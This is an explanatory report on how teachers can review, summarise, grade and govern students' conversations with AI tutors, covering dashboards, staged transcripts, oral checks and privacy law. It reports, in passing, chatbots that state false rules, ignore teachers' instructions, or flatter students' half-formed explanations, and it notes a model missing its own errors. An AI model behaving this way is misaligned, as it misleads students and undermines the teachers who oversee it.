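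The design uses two AIs. The first tutors the student. A filter removes sensitive information from the conversation before the system stores it. When the session ends, the second AI sorts the student's messages by type, such as planning a solution or finding a bug. It then writes a short account of what the student was trying to do, where they had difficulty and how the session developed.

The instructor sees this account along with a chart of the message types and a list of possible risks. The example risks are things the student does, such as asking for direct answers, not checking replies or repeating a misconception. They don't include mistakes by the tutoring AI, which would be at least as important to know about.

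Ma and colleagues loaded 230 sessions from 22 students in an introductory programming class into the prototype. Reading them all at three minutes each would take eleven and a half hours. Six university instructors and eight students explored the dashboard for about half an hour during a workshop. On a five-point scale, the instructors gave it an average of 4.67 for saving time and 4.5 for usefulness, and all six gave it a 4 for trustworthiness.

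The trust rating is weak evidence because the prototype did not let instructors compare a summary with the conversation behind it, so they rated how trustworthy the summaries seemed. Ma and colleagues did not measure the summaries' accuracy and acknowledge that the summaries may be incomplete or wrong.

Some instructors noticed the problem. One asked for a way to inspect details for at-risk students, and another suggested letting students choose how much to share. Ma and colleagues conclude that a future version could show summaries by default and give access to more evidence for a good reason.

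The students were comfortable sharing a general summary, the concepts they had asked about and their progress. Some did not want to share exact conversations or the number of questions they had asked, and one wanted "immature ideas or incorrect hypotheses" to stay private. That is understandable, but a teacher can't correct an incorrect hypothesis, such as the claim that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4, without learning about it in some form. A summary could describe the misconception without quoting the student, though the teacher would then have to trust the AI's interpretation.

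### What teachers want to see, and what they still read

Teachers in two 2026 studies mostly wanted a quick signal first, with the option to look closer. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (Riahi, Li and colleagues, 2026), 27 American middle school teachers set up and tested their own chatbots in workshops. When asked about a possible dashboard, teachers wanted to see which students were ahead, behind, or struggling. One wanted flags for urgent cases "instead of having to check each individual one". Others preferred a summary, with access to the full history if something looked wrong. One teacher warned that parents might object to constant monitoring.

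These teachers were imagining a tool they had not yet used with a class, but teachers in the Colleague AI pilot had used theirs. During a lesson, their dashboard showed whether each student had started or finished, when they were last active and how many messages they had sent. Students could call the teacher into a chat, and the teacher could get a summary of it with one click. In interviews with ten of the teachers, Liu and colleagues found that these simple signals made it easier to decide whom to help.

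The teachers still had to review transcripts across the class to check that students were using the chatbot properly. Some students who couldn't get direct answers from it got them elsewhere, for example from ChatGPT, and pasted them into the chat. On a dashboard that counts messages, these students look busy and may even appear to have finished early.

A conversation can also stay on topic without involving much thought. GPT-4.1 mini labelled 71% of the pilot's conversations as fully on track and fewer than 1% as off track. But in 38% of conversations, students' thinking was less demanding than the teacher's task required. That share rose to 46% when the task required strategic thinking, such as comparing arguments or justifying a claim with evidence. A researcher who coded 50 conversations agreed with the model on 87% of the most important labels, so the exact figures are uncertain, but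 the gap is large enough that "on track" doesn't reliably mean the student did the intended reasoning.

Teachers who set up their own chatbots also need to know whether the chatbots follow instructions. In Riahi and colleagues' workshops, a language model rated eight of the 27 chatbots as not adequately following their teachers' rules. One teacher told a chatbot not to give the answer, and found that it followed this instruction with one underlying model but not with another. An alert for broken rules would be easier to build than one for false statements, because the program could compare each reply with the teacher's written instructions.

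One of the eight programming educators interviewed about *ClassAid* similarly said that the dashboard could highlight students who often asked for answers, but that an educator had to search through those students' conversations to find out what they had asked.

### What does a teacher who reads only summaries miss?

An accurate summary can leave out the sentence that misled the student. Here is an invented summary of the decimals transcript:

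> The student first thought 0.35 was larger than 0.4. The chatbot gave the correct answer and explained how to compare decimals. The student then applied the explanation to a new pair.

Every sentence in the summary is true, if a false explanation counts as an explanation. A teacher who read it would probably conclude that the student had made progress. It leaves out that the chatbot's rule was false and that the student's last answer was wrong. It also leaves out the student's reason, that 35 is more than 4, which the teacher needs to choose a good follow-up question.

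A leading model of late 2026 would very likely spot an error this simple if asked to check the chatbot's statements. But a model asked only to describe what the student did may report the explanation without checking it. A model may also miss its own errors, as GPT-5.2 did in Kasneci and Kasneci's study of sycophancy.

Summaries can hide poor teaching as well as false statements. In an example from Liu and colleagues' *EduWild* codebook, a chatbot explains division using limits, a concept from calculus, to a student who has never seen a fraction. An accurate summary of that chat would be "The student asked about division and received a detailed explanation." In another example, a student is stuck on a proof, and the chatbot explains the whole proof without asking what the student has tried. A summary might describe this as helpful support.

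Lists of common questions have a different weakness, because a student who is confident in a false rule has no reason to ask about it. If many students got the same false rule from the chatbot, their original question might appear on the list, but the teacher would still have to look up the chatbot's answer.

Teachers can reduce these losses by asking for a summary that quotes the student's reasons and any general rule the chatbot stated, word for word, with the message numbers. The teacher could then check the rule in seconds and open the conversation at the right place. In the decimals transcript, the quotation "the decimal with fewer digits is bigger" would be enough for a teacher to spot the error.

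Teachers could also read only what the students wrote. A typical *EduWild* conversation contains about thirty words from the student, so 120 conversations would come to roughly 3,600 words, or 15 minutes of reading. The actual total would be higher, since a few students write much more than the rest. In the decimals transcript, teachers would see both of the student's wrong answers but not where the second one came from. A reply such as "yes, the second one" also means nothing without the chatbot's question.

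### How many errors do teachers find in transcripts?

There appears to be no published experiment measuring how many errors teachers find in student–chatbot transcripts that contain a known number of them. Without one, nobody can say how much a teacher misses, even with time to read every word.

The closest evidence comes from tasks other than reviewing transcripts. Jeong and colleagues' beginner tutors noticed only 7% of students' wrong ideas, but they were teaching at the same time and looking for misconceptions, not chatbot errors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tutors who checked LearnLM's drafts message by message identified five factual errors, but nobody knows how many they missed. Experienced teachers with time to reread may do much better, but they may also skim, especially after fifty chats in which nothing was wrong.

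Researchers could use planted errors to test how well teachers review transcripts, as well as how closely tutors check AI drafts. They could give teachers a fixed amount of time with the full transcripts, the summaries, or the transcripts plus alerts, then count the errors found and the correct statements wrongly marked as errors. This would also show whether summaries free up time for closer reading or lead teachers to read less.

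The missing number affects the alert calculation too, because a teacher who opens a flagged chat still has to recognise the error. In the hypothetical example, the alert flags 80 of every 100 chats with a chatbot error. If teachers recognised the error in 70% of those, a figure invented for illustration, they would find 56. False alarms might lower this further, since a teacher who has opened several harmless chats may read the next one less carefully. An alert that quotes the suspicious sentence should help, because the teacher can check one claim instead of searching the whole conversation.

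### Dividing the time

Until such evidence exists, combining methods is safer than relying on any one of them. With an alert like the hypothetical one, a teacher of 120 students could read the 20 or so flagged chats in an hour and ten randomly chosen others in another half hour. That would take an hour and a half instead of six hours.

The teacher reads the random chats to check the alert. About 2.4% of the unflagged chats would contain an error, so a sample of ten would most likely contain none, and finding none in one week is little evidence that the alert works. Over ten assignments, the teacher would read 100 unflagged chats and could expect to find two or three missed errors. If the teacher found ten, the alert would be missing far more errors than expected.

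A teacher can read a list of common questions in a few minutes and use it to test the chatbot. If thirty students asked how to compare decimals, the teacher can ask the chatbot that question several times and check the reasons it gives. A false rule in its answers may explain errors in many conversations, without the teacher having to open them.

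## Can transcripts be trusted as evidence for grades?

Grading chats gives students a reason to leave out the embarrassing parts or to get clever questions from another chatbot. A few missing conversations matter little when a teacher uses transcripts to plan the next lesson. Some teachers still grade chats, and they have a reasonable case for doing so.

### Why grade the conversation?

Kentz (2026), in *Want Students to Think With AI?*, starts from the Tennessee study in which most students rarely used Khanmigo. He argues that when AI help is optional, students skip the tutor that asks questions and get answers from a chatbot in another tab. If a school requires the tutor, students can still type as little as possible, but grading the conversation gives them a reason to put some thought into it.

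Another argument is that finished work is now weak evidence of thinking, since a chatbot can produce most of it. The MIT Press Reader's *AI Can Teach Our Students the Art of Dialogue* therefore proposes that students hand in a conversation with an AI instead of an essay, and that the teacher grade both its substance and how it develops.

#### Kentz's method

Kentz's EconEdLink slides, *Rethinking Assessment in the Age of AI* (2025), recommend first teaching the subject with pen and paper. Students then read a strong and a weak chat about similar tasks. In one pair about *Romeo and Juliet*, the weak chat amounts to telling the AI to do the work. In the strong one, the student plans an analysis of the characters' psychology and gradually makes the requests more specific. The class discusses the difference and writes the grading criteria with the teacher.

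EdSurge reports that students reflect before and after their own chat. A chat at Kentz's limit of about ten messages would take roughly three minutes to read at the typical message lengths in the *EduWild* study, though students working for a grade will probably write more.

In *Stop Skimming Chats, Start Annotating Them*, Kentz also asks students to note what they were thinking when they wrote a message and how they judged the reply. Kontorovich and Wallach found that prompts leave out this information. Students can partly make up for a thoughtless chat by explaining it well. Kentz considers one such exercise a semester plenty because it takes so much preparation. He also sells training and consulting based on the method, so he has an interest in its success.

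In one version of the task, students explain a concept such as tangent lines to an AI playing a confused classmate. Kentz warns in *Make Them Teach It* that the AI tends to accept a half-formed explanation and compliment the student. Teachers therefore have to grade the explanation itself and ignore the AI's praise.

Kentz and Aimée Skidmore tried the method for four weeks with 21 students in their final years at an international school in Switzerland. The students used ChatGPT to brainstorm for a media analysis and handed in their full transcripts. Their grades depended on how precisely they asked questions, how critically they responded to suggestions and whether they kept ownership of the thinking. Afterwards, 18 said their approach to AI had changed, and the number who felt completely confident of getting good responses rose from two to 11. Two students became much more confident but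 had a dismissive attitude, a combination Kentz considers worrying.

The pilot had no control group, and most of its data are students' own reports. Such reports can't show whether the students with the best grades had thought most carefully.

### A course that grades AI-use logs

At Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, students in a course on AI-assisted literature reviews document all their AI use. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes the course's first run, in spring 2026. Weekly assignments made up 60% of the grade. With each one, students submitted their exact prompts, the AI's output, how they had checked it and what errors they had found. The grade covered both the quality of the work and the completeness of the documentation.

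A grader can see whether a student filled in every field, but not whether the student listed every conversation. As a partial safeguard, the course also requires students to be able to explain and defend their work in discussions and peer review.

For the final literature review, students wrote the methods section without AI-generated text. Those who had deliberately decided how to use AI described their methods accurately and specifically. Others were vague or wrongly described the checks they had carried out. Gogovi gives no counts, but the exercise is an easy way to find students who kept detailed logs without understanding much of what they did.

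Students' average rating of their own ability to attribute AI assistance rose from 2.12 to 4.12 out of 5. The course had just spent 13 weeks teaching them to do this, and the survey didn't test whether their logs were complete. Several students also found the weekly assignments too long, which might tempt some to leave things out of the log.

### Can an AI score the transcripts?

In autumn 2025, students in a cloud computing course at the Indian Institute of Science learned much of the material by chatting with an AI instructor in class. Simmhan and Kulkarni (2025), in *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education*, explain how a second AI scored the chats. Each student uploaded the transcript at the end of the lesson, and GPT-4o mini rated three things:

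- the share of the week's subtopics that the student discussed
- the depth of the discussion of each subtopic, from 0 (a brief mention) to 3 (reasoning or clarification in depth)
- the number of words per student message

Each student then received a report by email. The scores served as feedback and did not count towards grades, which depended largely on supervised quizzes without AI.

Between two weeks of the course, median coverage fell from 52.5% to 31.0% of subtopics, while median depth rose from 1.33 to 2.06. Simmhan and Kulkarni interpret this as a move towards more focused inquiry. The change may also reflect the different topics, or students running out of time, since they often spent too long on the first subtopics. Simmhan and Kulkarni report no comparison with human ratings and had not yet linked the scores to quiz results.

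Bousmah (2026), in *LLMography*, tested another scoring program on conversations from 19 engineering students. The conversations averaged 86.8 out of 100 for "human direction" (how far the student steered the work). The three with only one turn averaged 97, and the other 16 averaged 85. One of the three scored 100 for human direction and 0 for how well a reader could trace the final product to the chat, yet the program did not label it "insufficient traceability". A human reader would probably have questioned these results, but Bousmah did not compare the program's scores with human ones.

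#### Agreement with human raters

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* does make this comparison. GPT-5 and human raters scored conversations on qualities such as whether the student sought understanding or answers. The result depended on how much GPT-5 read at a time:

| What GPT-5 scored | Correlation, one exchange at a time | Correlation, whole conversation at once |
|---|---|---|
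| Seeking understanding rather than answers | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Engaging in a real dialogue | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Resisting the chatbot's guidance | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Two human raters scored the same qualities with an agreement (kappa) of 0.58 to 0.67. The comparison is rough because kappa and correlation are different measures, but scoring one exchange at a time seems to come close to the level of agreement between human raters. Pasting a whole chat into a chatbot and asking for a grade, as a teacher might do, is a weaker method than scoring each exchange separately.

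Agreement with human raters shows that the AI interprets a chat much as they do. It can't show who wrote the student's messages, because the raters didn't know either. The dialogue formula also gives a weight of 40% to the number of turns and 15% to acknowledgements such as "I see." That is sensible for studying students who don't know the formula, but if grades depended on it, students could raise their scores by chatting longer and saying "I see" more often.

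Even a well-tested score needs a person who is accountable for it. A teacher makes this argument for every grade in EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, and notes that New York City's school guidance doesn't allow AI to replace educators' decisions.

### Why many instructors collect logs but don't grade them

*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion at a two-hour online workshop about assessment in computing courses, which 73 people joined on 28 July 2026. The workshop produced no measurements, and it attracted educators who already believed that assessment had to change. The paper is useful for learning what problems instructors have met, but it can't show how common those problems are.

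Participants in the room on fairness described collecting AI logs, accounts of how students' code developed, and reflections. They used these to make students think about their work, to signal that AI was allowed, and to improve the course. According to the report's overview, they all said they do not grade this material, but the section on the room itself says only that they "generally" did not consider the records reliable enough for grading. That section also mentions a rubric that split credit roughly in thirds, so at least one participant may have given credit for process.

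Their main objection was that students choose what to report. Some omit uses of AI or admit only the harmless ones. Others don't realise that an AI-written answer above their search results counts as AI, or declare no use to avoid writing out the details. Honest students can therefore have worse-looking records than dishonest ones.

#### Records of a process that never happened

Students can also use AI to produce the record. One participant had asked for transcripts of students' evaluations of AI-written work and found that AI had produced the evaluations too. Another proposed requiring the finished work, annotated logs and a video reflection, since a video is harder to generate. The discussion's facilitator had already tried videos, but his students had used AI to write the scripts.

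*Beyond AI Delegation* (2026) takes the opposite view. It proposes a portfolio for secure programming courses that includes a chat log, a written justification and the corrected code, and claims that AI cannot meaningfully fake any part of it. It argues that a student who outsources the project will have a chat log with no analysis. This holds if the student submits the original chat, but a student could stage another chat that includes analysis and submit that instead.

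Staging a chat takes little skill. Suppose a student gets a finished answer from one chatbot, then asks it to write eight messages that a thoughtful student might send, including a plausible mistake and a moment of insight. The student types these into a new chat and shares the link. The link and the chatbot's replies are real, but the student didn't do the thinking that the messages appear to show.

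Students with better AI tools can presumably stage better chats. Akbar and colleagues point out that a grade for process would then partly measure what students can afford, which makes the grade hard to interpret.

### What would reveal a gap?

A transcript can mislead a grader if, for example, the student used a second chatbot, deleted a conversation, had help from someone in the room, or staged the chat. The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of check would reveal, based on how the checks work rather than on tests with known cases.

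| Problem | Share link | Platform log | Edit history of the work | Short oral follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second chatbot | No | No, if it is outside the platform | Sometimes, as a large paste | Sometimes, if the student can't explain the work |
| Deleted conversation | No | Yes, if the platform keeps it | Rarely | Rarely |
| Spoken help | No | No | Rarely | Rarely, but it shows what the student understands now |
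| Staged chat | No | Sometimes, from the timing | Sometimes, if the work came before the chat | Often, unless the student has rehearsed |
| Cost | A few seconds per student | A school platform and access to students' chats | Suitable software and time to interpret it | Ten hours for 120 students at five minutes each |

A share link proves little more than that a conversation took place. A platform log protects better against deletion, but students can use other tools that it doesn't record. *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) warns that its logs of 48 students contain nothing about their use of tools such as ChatGPT. In interviews for *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), one professor said that students used the course's practice exam AI extensively but "just use their own AI tools" for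 the weekly assignment.

Edit histories can fill some of these gaps, as Jin and colleagues showed with their records of pasted code. Some workshop participants set many small milestones and look for sudden large changes between saved versions. The dates in an edit history can also expose a staged chat. If a student finished the essay on Monday and brainstormed ideas for it with a chatbot on Tuesday, the teacher can ask why. But a large paste may come from the student's own notes, and a student can retype a chatbot's answer instead of pasting it.

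Spoken help is the hardest to detect and often the least worrying. If a friend explains decimals over lunch, the student may then write excellent messages to the chatbot without having worked out the idea alone. Few teachers would object, unless the grade was meant to measure independent work.

#### Asking the student

In a short oral follow-up, a student explains the work without AI. One workshop participant reported that students who had done their own work answered the first question within 30 seconds and knew where to look in their code, while the others spent the full ten minutes searching through it.

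Other participants objected that a student can study AI-written work well enough to explain it. They recommended asking the student to change or extend the work, which is harder to rehearse. For a chat about decimals, a teacher could ask which is larger, 0.3 or 0.47, and why. A student who picks 0.3 after writing a perfect explanation in the chat may have copied it, or may have understood it and since forgotten it, but either way the teacher knows what to teach next.

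*Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) describes a data visualisation course that added short questions when students presented their lab work. Students seemed to understand their code better than the previous year's students had. The instructors couldn't tell whether the students had learned more or the questions had only made their understanding visible, but even the latter would be useful for grading.

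Oral follow-ups can be unfair to students who are nervous, have certain disabilities or aren't fluent in the language. They also take time, which educators can save by questioning a random selection of students each week. Questioning 12 of 120 students for five minutes each takes an hour a week. Over ten weeks, each student is questioned once on average, though about 35% are never questioned if every week's draw is independent. The possibility of being questioned may still encourage all of them to prepare.

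AI could take over some of the questioning. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), the instructor and a teaching assistant checked the AI's grades by grading all 36 exams themselves, but the AI's grades have yet to be compared with those of experts who haven't seen them. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes written exams by chat, on which AI graders disagreed systematically with each other. Two of the researchers regraded ten cases, most chosen because of such disagreements, and were about as inconsistent as the AI graders. These exams didn't count towards course grades, so students had little reason to cheat.

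### Have researchers checked transcripts against other evidence?

Studies that directly compare students' submitted transcripts with complete platform logs or with students' spoken explanations are hard to find. *Generative AI in Higher Education Laboratory Learning* (2026) comes closest, comparing chat logs with final lab reports. Two researchers independently coded the logs and reports. They counted a link as strong only when a specific decision, product or justification appeared in both, since a shared topic could be a coincidence. Even with this strict rule, they did not use the results to judge individual students.

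Figures on disclosure suggest that voluntary records are far from complete. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a UK business school where 74% of students did not fill in a mandatory declaration of AI use, though some may have had nothing to declare. In a survey at a law faculty, 71% of 94 respondents said they don't disclose AI use in their work.

Even when students are rewarded for disclosing AI use, teachers can't be sure they report all of it. The visualisation course gave extra credit for disclosure, and students reported using AI in 25 of 38 submissions for the first assignment but only 17 of 39 for the second. Students may have used AI less or just reported it less. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) explains that surveys have the same weakness because students may hide their use to appear competent or avoid disapproval.

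### Feedback, grades and misconduct

How much a gap in a transcript matters depends on how the teacher uses the transcript. An incomplete transcript is usually good enough for feedback. If the student in the decimals transcript hands in only that one chat, the teacher can still correct both false rules. The student also gains nothing by staging a chat, because the feedback would address mistakes that aren't the student's own.

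Kentz grades students on how well they conduct a conversation with a chatbot, so it does no harm if they perform for the grader, as they would in a debate or an oral exam. For this kind of grade, the teacher only needs to know that the students wrote their own messages. A supervised half-hour in class, on a platform that keeps every chat, would prevent most use of a second chatbot and most deletion of conversations.

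A transcript is much weaker evidence that a student did the thinking behind another piece of work, such as an essay written at home. Several workshop participants preferred to give high-stakes credit mainly for work they could verify directly, and to treat take-home assignments as practice. *Use of AI Tools* (2026), a set of guidelines for computing colleges, recommends interviewing students after unsupervised assignments and basing a substantial part of the grade on the understanding they show. Teachers could still give a few points for a transcript's completeness, as long as nobody treats those points as a measure of reasoning.

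A misconduct case needs stronger evidence than a grade does, because a mistake can do lasting harm to an innocent student. A missing chat may mean that the student deleted it, never had one or lost access to the account. A poor oral answer may come from nerves, and workshop participants found it more informative to compare the answer with the submitted work. A student who can't say what a variable does in flawless code raises more suspicion than one who can't explain flawed, unfinished code, since the second student may simply be struggling.

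Grading AI-assisted work depends first on what the rules allowed. One participant described a student whose code was clearly AI-written but who could answer every question about it. The others replied that if the course permitted AI, the student deserved credit for using it well. If it didn't, the problem was that the student had broken the rule, not the oral performance. They suggested giving the submitted work less weight and the oral assessment more when misconduct can't be established.

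## Who may read students' conversations, and how does being read affect students?

Suppose the student in the decimals transcript adds a line after turn 3: "sorry, I'm slow today, mum's back in hospital and I didn't sleep". A maths teacher who opens the chat to look for false rules now knows about the health of the student's mother, who never used the chatbot. The student may have wanted to tell someone, or may not have thought about anyone reading it.

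Students probably make more remarks of this kind in chats than in exercise books, because a chatbot answers at any hour and often sympathetically. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for England, says suppliers' products should be able to recognise disclosures about feelings or family, mentions of depression or self-harm, sudden increases in requests for help, and bursts of use at night. The list doesn't show how common such messages are.

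### Reading to teach, to protect or to punish

A teacher who reads chats to plan a lesson needs to see the students' wrong ideas and the chatbot's errors. Remarks about a parent's illness rarely help with planning, and the teacher often needs only a sample or summary of the chats.

Someone who reads transcripts to keep students safe needs to see the exact words quickly. If a student writes about self-harm on Monday, a teacher who finds the message in a random sample on Friday is too late. The reader also needs training that most subject teachers don't have.

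Discipline differs from the other two purposes because the reader suspects a particular student, so the school should keep the record intact and let the student respond to it. A student who typed "just give me the answer" during ungraded practice can fairly object if that line is brought up in a misconduct hearing months later. Permission to open a chat for one of these purposes therefore shouldn't automatically cover the others.

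### When is a chat an education record in the United States?

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) applies to schools and universities that receive funding from the US Department of Education. It protects education records, meaning those that relate directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains.

A chat that a school's AI tutor saves under a student's name very likely meets both conditions, even if it sits on a company's server. A chat on the student's own ChatGPT account doesn't, because the school isn't keeping it. If the student hands in a copy and the school files it, that copy becomes a record. An AI-written summary on a school dashboard is probably a record too.

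Parents can ask to see their child's education records and ask the school to correct any that are inaccurate or misleading. These rights pass to the student at 18, or earlier if the student starts college. Being able to request a correction could matter to the curious students in the Colleague AI pilot whom the reports described as less engaged.

FERPA lets school staff see a record without the family's consent if they have a "legitimate educational interest" in it, as defined by the school. A maths teacher normally has such an interest in their own class's maths chats, but a colleague's curiosity doesn't qualify. The same rule applies whether a teacher is looking for misconceptions or cheating, as long as the school counts both as part of the job. FERPA sets no general period for keeping chats.

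Companies usually gain access as the school's contractors. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026), the company acts as a "School Official" under the school's direct control and may use student data only for the agreed purposes. It forwards parents' requests for their child's data to the school. It deletes the data within 30 days of the end of the contract, unless it needs them to comply with the law, settle a dispute or combat harmful use. These terms do not determine which teachers can open a chat.

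#### COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get parental consent before they collect data from children under 13 (Gioino, 2026, *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate*). It doesn't cover older students. A company that provides a chatbot on a school's behalf may leave it to the school to obtain any consent needed, as Microsoft does. COPPA therefore affects whether a ten-year-old can use an AI tutor, but not who at the school may read the chat.

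### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's standards for products used in schools and colleges, last updated on 19 January 2026, explicitly cover AI tutors. Under the standards, a product should record both prompts and responses, and alert a supervisor when a student tries to reach harmful content or discloses something that suggests a safeguarding problem. It should also have contact details for the school's safeguarding lead before anyone starts using it.

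Teachers should receive less than the full text. The standards call for reports on how long each student used the product, how often they asked it to do their thinking, and how personal their conversations became. The report on personal conversations should not directly disclose what the student wrote. A teacher could learn that the student in the decimals transcript had shared something personal without reading about the hospital.

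The reports on thinking deserve some caution. The standards count pasting text into an answer box as a sign that a student is handing the work over to the chatbot, but pasting alone doesn't show that.

Under the department's standards, products should store only the minimum data necessary for monitoring and safeguarding, restrict access to authorised staff, and use the data for nothing else. Read strictly, the last condition would stop a teacher from using a stored chat to plan a lesson. That is very unlikely to be the intention, because under the same standards teachers should receive reports about learning. The department doesn't say who counts as authorised or how many months of data count as the minimum.

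The standards are guidance, written mainly for suppliers, but data protection law is binding. The Department for Education refers suppliers to the UK privacy regulator's code for children's services, which specifies that children should be clearly told if someone is monitoring them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems and, among those it allows, regulates "high-risk" systems most strictly. In education, these include systems that evaluate learning outcomes. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026), the category covers only evaluation that counts towards a grade, a qualification or a similar decision. It excludes tutoring systems that give feedback and platforms that inform teachers about students' engagement and progress.

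An ordinary AI tutor is therefore not high-risk, but a small change in use can make it so. The Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that writes a report at the end of each unit to help students improve. The system is high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to decide end-of-term grades. By the same logic, a European university could copy the Indian Institute of Science's AI scoring of chats without taking on the stricter duties if the scores served only as feedback, but the duties would apply if the scores counted towards grades.

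Having a teacher confirm each grade wouldn't stop a system from being classed as high-risk. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement doesn't affect that classification, although the rules require human involvement in high-risk systems.

#### Oversight and logs

Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes overriding its output and staying aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Under Article 26, the school or university using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An institution would have difficulty showing compliance if a teacher approved 120 AI-written grades without opening a chat.

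Article 26 also requires the school to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. These logs record events that help people trace how the system behaved. They don't have to contain full conversations, so this rule doesn't create a general duty to keep transcripts or give every teacher a right to read them.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply to education from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The guidelines are not binding, and their examples may change before the Commission adopts the final version, which it plans to do by the end of 2026.

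The EU AI Act already bans AI that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so the ban does not seem to cover a dashboard like SchoolAI's, which colours typed chats by their tone. It would probably cover a voice tutor that inferred boredom from how a student sounded. General data protection law covers both tools.

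### What schools decide for themselves

At least 37 American states and the District of Columbia have given schools guidance on AI, according to Chalkbeat's *States urge schools to use AI, but leave teachers on their own* (2026). The review, which concerns cheating, found few concrete steps that teachers could take against it. More than a third of the states urge schools not to rely only on AI detectors, which can flag genuine student writing. Without a reliable detector, teachers have one more reason to ask students for their chat transcripts, though students can stage those.

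The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* addresses access more directly. It suggests that districts ask suppliers who can access the data and when they delete it. These are good questions, but the district still has to decide which answers are acceptable. The guidance also tells districts to require human review when they use AI for grading, placement or discipline.

#### The AFT–Microsoft standard

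Microsoft and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, signed the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) on 7 September 2026. The standard belongs to the National Academy for AI Instruction, the AFT's training programme for teachers. Under the agreement, every prompt a student types and every reply tied to that student are student data, which belong to the school and its students. Microsoft may not sell the data, use them for advertising or train AI models on them, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security.

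Schools choose how long to keep chats. Once a school orders a deletion, Microsoft has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems, so a chat may still exist after teachers can no longer see it. For its own use, the Academy intends to delete conversations at the end of each session unless it has a specific educational reason to keep them. A school that did the same would protect its students well, but its teachers would have no transcripts to read the next day.

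Under the agreement, the Academy will teach educators not to use AI for automated disciplinary recommendations, psychological assessment, or surveillance meant to predict behaviour. The agreement doesn't specify which school staff may open a chat, and its detailed access controls apply to the company's employees.

Accounts differ on whether districts must request the protections. According to Gioino, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that they take effect on 1 November in every district the company works with, even if the district does nothing. Under the signed agreement, however, a district has to ask for them, and Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, describes them as protections that districts "can add" from that date. A district may therefore be unable to enforce them until it has asked for them.

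The table shows how these rules apply to an AI tutor a school provides, to a chatbot a student uses privately at home, and to the question of which staff may read the chats.

| Rule | School's AI tutor | Private chatbot at home | Which staff may read chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA | Yes, if the school is covered and keeps chats by student | Only copies the school keeps | Those with a legitimate educational interest |
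| COPPA | Users under 13 | Often, for users under 13 | Not addressed |
| English standards | Yes, as guidance | No | "Authorised staff" |
| EU high-risk duties | Only if its output counts towards grades or similar decisions, from December 2027 | No, unless it leads to a recognised credential | Not addressed |
| AFT–Microsoft standard | Microsoft's educational products, if the district adds the terms | No | Left to the school |

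In practice, the platform's settings often decide the matter, and a school that has never discussed access has in effect adopted the company's choice.

### Do students ask less when a teacher can read the chat?

Students who expect a teacher to read their chats may ask fewer questions, hide their confusion or take embarrassing questions to another chatbot. To show that being read causes any of this, researchers would need to compare these students with similar students who don't expect to be read. The trials in Turkey, Sierra Leone and the UK didn't make this comparison. In the LearnLM trial, for example, a human tutor saw the conversation in every chat session, so there was no group whose chats went unread.

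Students express discomfort about being read, as some did in the workshop on *MRDash*, which hides raw chats from instructors by default. But that doesn't show what they would type if they knew a teacher could read it.

The StudyChat course provides a little evidence of behaviour, since 31% of its students did not consent to share their chats with researchers and are missing from the dataset. These students may have been private, busy or uninterested, and their decision doesn't show that they asked the chatbot different questions.

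#### How to measure the effect

Researchers could give all students the same AI tutor and randomly vary one sentence on the opening screen. For example, some students might read "Your teacher can read this chat" and others "Your teacher will see only a summary for the whole class". Each sentence would have to be true for the students who saw it.

To learn how being read affects students, researchers could count how often students admit confusion or offer an answer they are unsure of, and then compare the groups on an unaided test. Counting messages would not be enough. If being read had stopped only the off-topic cluster of messages in the Arlington physics course, the September total would have fallen by 38%, even though students would have asked just as many physics questions.

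Researchers would also have to ask about students' use of other chatbots. Some students in the Colleague AI pilot switched to ChatGPT to get direct answers, and students who want privacy could do the same. The school's platform would then record fewer questions even though students were asking just as many.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose students send eight messages on average, with a standard deviation of six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to an average of six, researchers would need about 140 students in each group. For a drop to seven, they would need about 560. Randomising whole classes would stop classmates from comparing their screens, but it would require even more students. If a teacher switches on chat access and conversations are slightly shorter the following week, that is very weak evidence that being read changed how students write.

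### The case for access and the case for limits

Safety is the most urgent reason for access, because a student in danger may tell a chatbot before telling an adult. Alerting a trained safeguarding lead is faster than having every teacher read every chat, and it exposes less of what students write. Alerts will miss some students, and a teacher who happens to read the right chat may find one of them. Even so, it is poor safety practice for a school to rely on teachers to find students in crisis by reading chats in their spare time.

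The Stevens experiment found that students report few of the chatbot's mistakes, which strengthens the case for letting people read transcripts for teaching. Someone has to check the chatbot's messages, but they don't always need to know whose chat it is. A reader could find the false rule about decimals in a transcript without a name. The teacher needs the name only afterwards, to correct the student who believed the rule, and a platform could reveal it then.

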